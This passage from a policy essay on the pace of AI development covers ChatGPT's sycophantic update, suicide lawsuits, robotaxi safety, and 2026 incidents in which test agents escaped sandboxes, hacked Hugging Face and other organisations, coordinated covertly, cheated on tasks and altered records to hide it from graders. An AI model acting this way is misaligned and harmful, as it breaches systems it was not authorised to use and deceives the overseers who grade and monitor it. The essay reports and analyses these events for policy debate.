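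The fault came from training, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

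The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, including those of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

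The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first, partial fix therefore came three days after the release began, and the full fix came after about five.

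This is fast by any standard in the history of technology, and OpenAI changed its procedures as well as the model. It said it would:

- block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the numbers look good;
- add tests for flattery;
- give more weight to testers' impressions;
- sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers before release;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

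These are a company's promises about its own conduct, but outsiders can at least check the announcements.

A few hundred test conversations would probably have revealed the fault before OpenAI released the update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. The company had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It had predicted the harm and written a rule against it, but did not test for it. The case is good evidence that a company can repair a hosted chatbot quickly, but little evidence that such harms are unforeseeable.

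The case does support Wentworth's worry about feedback. The A/B test was a small trial of the kind Wildavsky recommended, and it produced the wrong result because it measured whether users were pleased. A larger trial with the same measure would have produced the same wrong result with more confidence. Other evidence was needed to reveal the problem, and the testers had provided it before launch.

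ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them acted on bad advice during those days. If one in a million did something seriously harmful because of it, that would be up to 500 people, and probably no one would connect most of those cases with a software update.

### Young and vulnerable users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed to release GPT-4o in May 2024 with features meant to make users emotionally dependent, and that its systems tracked their son's decline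 without stopping the conversations.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before using it (Claims Journal, 2025). It also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge which side quotes them fairly.

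Other families and users soon brought similar claims. In November 2025, lawyers asked a California court to handle eight cases together, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and the court combined twelve, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight states followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents.

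These are all allegations, and no court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. Combining cases is not a ruling on their merits, and neither is the April 2026 decision by a federal judge reported in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge only allowed the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself to sue in federal court while his mother's estate sued in state court.

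Courts have not settled whether product liability law applies to chatbots. American product liability covers products but not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The same article says a Florida court treated Character AI's chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left that question open, and the parties settled before it reached the merits. More and Thierer would leave such harms to liability law, but that law cannot guide a company's design choices very well while its application is unsettled.

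OpenAI changed ChatGPT without waiting for a verdict in the Raines' lawsuit. On the day they sued, it announced improvements it hoped to make, such as easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That autumn, it offered parents controls that set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and alert them if its systems detect signs of possible self-harm. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although Thubron reports that it relaxed some restrictions on mental health a month later.

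The company had known for years that children were a concern, so poor foresight does not explain its delay in adding parental controls. In April 2023 it required users under 18 to have a parent's approval and said it was looking into ways to verify age. It did not release the controls until about two and a half years later.

There is little evidence on whether the safeguards work. A study by the research organisation RAND found that ChatGPT and two rival chatbots needed "further refinement" in how they answer questions about suicide (Fortune, 2025). The study predates the new controls, so it can serve only as a baseline. The quality of single answers is also an incomplete measure, because the lawsuits mostly concern conversations that lasted for months.

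If the allegations are true, the safeguards failed in a later case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced the alerts. His parents say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness. We can't tell from one failure how often the alerts work, and successes rarely make the news.

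Alerts are hard to get right even with a good detector. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 is in serious danger in a given month, and the system recognises 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among a million teenagers, it would send about 900 correct alerts and nearly 10,000 false ones. Parents might start ignoring the alerts, and some teenagers would stop confiding in anything that reports to their parents. In the Raine case, OpenAI said in its defence that the chatbot had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help. If so, such advice is not a sufficient safeguard, whoever was responsible for his death.

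### Why this harm took longer to trace

Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations immediately after an update with a known date, so people could compare ChatGPT's responses from before and after it and post the results. The alleged harm to vulnerable users builds up over months of private conversation. OpenAI has those conversations but usually doesn't learn what happened to the person, and the family members who do know may never have seen the conversations.

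Suicide also has many causes. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 45,000 deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 450 deaths a year, a change that would not be visible in national statistics. To detect it, researchers would need to compare similar groups of users, for instance by introducing a safeguard in some regions before others and linking the results to health records.

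OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering update in April did not address this problem. Raine had died two weeks before the update came out, and withdrawing it returned users to the previous version of GPT-4o. His parents allege that the model was already too sycophantic when OpenAI launched it in 2024. If they are right, OpenAI reversed a sudden, widely noticed change but left a milder form of the same fault in place.

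### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxis cause harm that is much easier to see. Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran them in San Francisco in 2023. Within fifteen months, Cruise had closed its service.

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports required by a federal order and compared them with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

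Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company supplied the mileage, but it could not easily have hidden the crashes. The human benchmark is less certain, because people do not report every minor crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Americans have roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death if humans had driven the distance in the study. Waymo would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average.

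Waymo has also had to correct its cars several times:

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

A recall here means a software update to cars that Waymo itself runs. Waymo had updated its whole fleet months before it filed the recall over barriers. But engineers can act quickly and still not fix the fault, as with the Comet in March 1954. Waymo's cars had 16 minor collisions with barriers between 2022 and 2024, and the school district in Austin said that cars continued to pass its buses illegally after Waymo had changed the software.

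On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car's software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that poor internet connections may have prevented some officials from seeing the dragging in the video.

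California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. A year later Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

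The software fault was serious, but Cruise could have told officials about it on the first day and updated the fleet within weeks. Concealing it did more lasting damage because regulators could no longer trust the reports they used to judge the cars. The case supports Short's worry about hidden errors, but Cruise was caught in three weeks because regulators could demand the full video and had the power to stop the cars.

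### A simulation from before there was data

In 2017, *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of simulated futures, early release nearly always saved more lives in the long run, in some cases more than half a million over 30 years. Cars released early start saving a few lives sooner, and driving more miles helps developers improve them.

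A smaller example shows how public anger could reverse the result. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars replace a tenth of their driving. Cars that are 10% safer save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer save 3,000. Releasing the first kind seven years before the second saves 2,800 lives. If anger over early crashes then delayed the better cars by one year, 3,000 more people would die, which is more than the early release saved. The Cruise case makes this a realistic concern, although the concealment probably caused more of the anger than the crash did.

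Later measurements make the choice in the simulation look rather artificial. By its own peer-reviewed figures, Waymo has passed the 75% mark for serious injuries, though the simulation's figure was for deaths. It did so while driving a tiny fraction of American miles, first with safety drivers and later without them, one city at a time and with state permits in California. Waymo learned from use, but on a small scale and under regulatory oversight. Its record doesn't show what would have happened if companies had sold millions of barely safer cars in 2020.

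### Control, reporting and counting

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on computers it controlled, and Waymo could update its whole fleet for a similar reason. Mistakes also spread faster under central control than in products that people install themselves. The flattering update reached every ChatGPT user within two days. A company with this control therefore needs to release changes in stages, to keep errors from reaching everyone as quickly as fixes do.

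Control is of little use if nobody outside the company knows something is wrong. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to a federal agency, so Cruise's omission broke the law as well as bringing bad publicity. The United States had no comparable national rule for chatbots when Raine died, and the public learned of his case because his parents sued.

A report also has to contain something countable. Investigators can divide self-driving cars' crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers. There is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager, so a company can sincerely believe it has fixed a problem when it hasn't. For the same reason, a regulator could restrict a chatbot that was saving lives without finding out.

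Openly released models lack the first of these advantages, because a developer cannot take back published weights. If OpenAI had published the April model's weights, some people might have kept running the old version because they never heard of the fault or because they preferred the flattery. When OpenAI argued in 2023 for learning from use, it also relied on offering its best models through its own services, where it can monitor misuse and act on it. A developer usually cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines, so it learns much less about problems and cannot fix the copies already in use.

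Open weights also help with correction, since anyone can fix their own copy without waiting for the developer. Websites that host models can slow the spread of a dangerous one by no longer distributing it. Neither measure works against people who want to keep the fault. OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that developers considering sharing weights should account for the ways a malicious person could modify the model, including by further training. Developers have to do this before release, because they can't update other people's copies afterwards. Even central control over a product doesn't address harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

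## The AI incidents of 2026 and the developers' pauses

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were still training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by running programs and using other tools. These incidents are evidence about how soon developers notice the harm their systems do. They also bear on Christiano's argument that developers can learn from weaker systems. That argument supports speed only if developers act on the mild failures they see.

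### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet connection, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out, searched online for the test answers and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

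OpenAI had received warnings for two months. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. One team at the company noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken control of the server, so they took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

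This resembles the failed first repair of the Comet. OpenAI's engineers fixed the server, but the managers in charge of incidents did not yet know that the agents were working together. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

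Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they got in, according to the blogger Dubach's retelling of its chronology. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about other suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with the breach on 20 July, and publicly named its own models as responsible the next day. Also on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of parts of OpenAI's systems.

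The slow response in May probably allowed training to reinforce the fault. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could pass messages and reach the internet, and its later review found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one task, an agent copied a hidden answer and the training process rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely. Unlike a carmaker that misses a bad brake, an AI developer that misses a fault during training may reinforce it.

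Agents also sometimes altered their records to hide the cheating from the system grading them. This is close to the hidden errors that Wentworth worries about. OpenAI could find the attempts afterwards because the models had described them openly in their written reasoning. This gave developers an independent check, but it works only while models keep writing down what they are doing.

### How long other incidents took to come out

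During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude broke out of an environment that should have been sealed and entered the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It said that they dated back to April and that it had set up the tests wrongly.

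OpenAI's agents also took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) reported that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI corrected the error, but nobody outside the company could learn from it, and the Hugging Face breach came soon afterwards.

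By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had gone too far on their websites during training and testing. Zahn counts four Australian government bodies among them in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. In one of the Australian cases, an agent reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June and the government heard about it in September.

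| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July, after 8–9 days | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude enters three companies' systems | From April | Unclear | 30 July, three to four months after the first |
| OpenAI agent accesses a Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September, after about three months |
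| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | June or earlier | Unclear | 4 September, after about three months |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Late September |

The delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because the table can include only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents when it announced the notifications, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The breach of Hugging Face was the most severe incident it had found by then.

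The outside review of that breach was also narrow. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. But OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, Fortune reported.

### Harm before release

The harm in these events came before any release, so "release it and fix it later" doesn't describe them. Staged release would not have protected Hugging Face, and neither would a law requiring approval before sale, since nobody was selling the research model. A rule would have to cover the testing itself, as American drug law has covered clinical trials since 1962.

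The incidents are awkward for supporters of precaution too. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests to find out which safeguards its models needed before release, as a cautious regulator would want. A law that required more such tests, but not secure places to run them, could have increased the danger.

Liability might work fairly well in the Hugging Face case, which favours More and Thierer, because Hugging Face can identify the company responsible and OpenAI can afford to pay. The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing stolen credentials and other traces. But a smaller organisation might never have noticed the intrusion or traced its source, and the wiki's moderators were deleting posts for weeks or months before the public knew whose agents had written them.

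### The optimistic reading

The damage was limited. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and someone using similar abilities to steal money or destroy data could have done far more damage.

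The safeguards on released products might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI later measured how often a model in the same test would compromise the computers around it, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to only one test. It suggests that the research setting was more dangerous than the product, and that OpenAI already had some of the tools it needed but was not using them in its research.

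Techno-optimists can also point to how much OpenAI learned from the real attack. Earlier tests had not led its managers to expect separate agents to organise themselves, share stolen credentials and attack an outside company. Afterwards, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the July records through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

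A replay is an easy test because engineers built the system knowing what the attack looked like. The incident of 20 September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had taken eight days to notice the July breach, so this is a large improvement in ten weeks. But it is a single case, and it shows that a model could still reach the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences.

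These events give Christiano's position some support. A fairly mild failure came first, people could see what had happened, and the developer repaired much of what had gone wrong. But OpenAI could have learned much of this from its own records in May and June, and it had the power to stop the tests before its agents broke into Hugging Face. So far, OpenAI has acted firmly only after a public failure, having responded weakly to private warnings, which is a poor basis for confidence about a system whose first serious failure might be irreparable.

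### What the developers did next

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. A second reason for caution was preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

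OpenAI also changed what its staff must do when they are unsure. Under the new rules, monitors aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations of critical security limits, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 27 June staff had instead let the test continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

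Anthropic also acted, halting external cybersecurity evaluations. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic temporarily paused some training as well.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says the pause lasted 11 days and that OpenAI built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed government websites, and calls it the second pause in three months.

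OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports in late September said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, the company confirmed that it was holding the model back to have more time to meet its safety standards. Unlike in the pauses, the company acted on test results before the model had harmed anyone outside, as far as anyone has reported, so the decision was closer to preventing harm than to repairing it.

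On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued more generally that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

The guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training that does not reward cheating, secure sandboxes, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would keep records that agents cannot alter, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and have strong models attack the sandbox to find weaknesses. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company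 or its release to customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. It had also come to believe that training frontier models responsibly meant giving them no live internet access.

A safety case reverses More's burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that a training run is safe enough, instead of requiring others to show that it is dangerous. That standard is still far weaker than proof of harmlessness. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. If OpenAI had written a safety case in early May, it might well have claimed that the sandbox would contain the agents. The safety case's value would have depended on whether someone with a reason to doubt that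 claim had tested it.

### The argument over pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems without stopping it. On 28 July, Sam Altman said that companies might have to do this to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that day making a similar point and asking the US government to act.

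Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that investment in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast to supervise. The other was that a more capable system that behaved like the agents in July could do far more damage. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that such agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

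Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with that access might have seen the message board in May, but someone would still have had to heed her warning.

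Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the economic models, a delay is useful only if people learn something during it. Amodei's answer is that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so researchers would be studying real systems during the delay instead of waiting for a theory. But he doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall, and his view that the reduction could be large is one expert's judgment.

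By Amodei's own account, the delay could do serious harm. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At the break-even rate of 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk per year of delay, a two-year slowdown would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The required reduction should actually be lower, because hospitals and laboratories could keep putting existing models to use while developers slowed work on new ones.

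Opponents objected quickly. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), an opinion article in Time, appeared sixteen days after Amodei's essay. A slowdown means a loss of benefits, and a company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei's second and third steps address this, but they depend on competitors and governments, and neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed the idea. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, which gives China little reason to join.

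Other critics think pacing asks for too little. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he worries that Anthropic's attempt to raise the industry's safety standards by competing at the frontier also encourages everyone to race, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what they are racing towards.

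Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible might still accept some pacing. Rao (2026) gave *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's two pauses in the summer and autumn, which lasted 14 and 11 days, illustrate one way this could work. If a developer lost 25 days in every 92-day quarter, it would have 67 days left for work. Precautions that slowed all its work by 10% but prevented the pauses would leave it the equivalent of about 83 days, so it would advance faster by being more careful. OpenAI actually lost less, because some work continued during the pauses.

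This argument supports caution only to the extent that it saves at least as much time as it takes. A slowdown of a year or two is many times longer than all of OpenAI's pauses combined, so an accelerationist would accept it only if she expected an accident bad enough to stop the industry for longer than that. She might also reply that the pauses were an overreaction to limited damage. But the shutdown of Cruise shows that one badly handled accident can end a business.

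Some people see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Amodei's essay can be read as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share offering, and that two American companies dominate the frontier. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a possible share offering when Amodei published the essay. Amodei's financial interest and Andreessen's investments are reasons to check their arguments carefully, but they don't make either argument wrong.

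Whether a slowdown would benefit incumbents depends on what it covers. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 and improves by 20 points a year, while a rival's scores 80 and improves at the same rate. If both must halve their pace, the rival stays 20 points behind. If the limit applies only to models above 100, the leader gains 10 points a year while the rival keeps gaining 20 until it reaches 100 a year later, which halves the gap. Expensive requirements such as constant monitoring and detailed safety cases favour large companies if they apply to everyone, because small developers have less revenue to pay for them. Exempting developers well behind the frontier would avoid most of that problem and place the burden on the companies whose agents caused the incidents of 2026.

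## Government policy and public opinion on the pace of AI

Amodei's plan needs government help, but since January 2025 the American government has mostly wanted AI to advance faster. Its officials have removed or opposed many of the rules that apply before a technology does harm, as permissionless innovation requires. They have paid much less attention to how to repair the harm afterwards.

### American policy since January 2025

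President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan and told them to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

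Biden's rule gave officials information without making anyone wait for approval. Officials need that information to repair harms as much as to prevent them, and Trump's order did not replace the rule.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that established companies often ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The speech did not repeal any rules, but it gave the administration's reasons for doing so. Vance added that not every safety concern should be dismissed, though he said little about how governments would deal with harm after release.

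The administration published its AI Action Plan that July. Agencies were to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding how much AI funding to give it. The plan also did more than the January order to deal with side-effects. The government was to prepare for AI incidents, test the most capable models for national security risks, and fund research into how models work.

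Two other parts of the plan make it harder to fix harms later. The plan told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders, and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. The Commission acts largely after companies have broken the law, so this would weaken the kind of enforcement that Thierer wanted instead of advance rules. The plan also encouraged developers to publish model weights, which nobody can take back.

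In June 2026 Trump restored a weaker version of what he had revoked. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

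Much of the June order concerns resilience. It set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute fixes, and it directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal law against hacking punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, so it applies more easily to a criminal who uses an AI system than to a developer that loses control of one, as happened at Hugging Face the following month.

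### The September accord

After that summer's incidents, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
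- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't remove any rules or create any that a court could enforce. It covers training as well as released models. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company chooses its own auditor and, for now, its own testing method.

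In the accord, the companies promised to fix faults in their own systems, but none of the four commitments requires them to tell the people affected or compensate them. The accord would not have obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government sooner that an agent had entered the Medicare portal.

On 3 December the White House and the companies set dates for some of this work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore have to start checking a company's controls before it has finished writing the standards for them.

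The signatories disagree about what the accord is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The text allows either view, since it says that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense.

### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules made in advance of harm come from the states. California and New York, for example, require developers of the most capable models to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to block such laws for ten years by adding a moratorium to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, its main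 champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Colorado nevertheless replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

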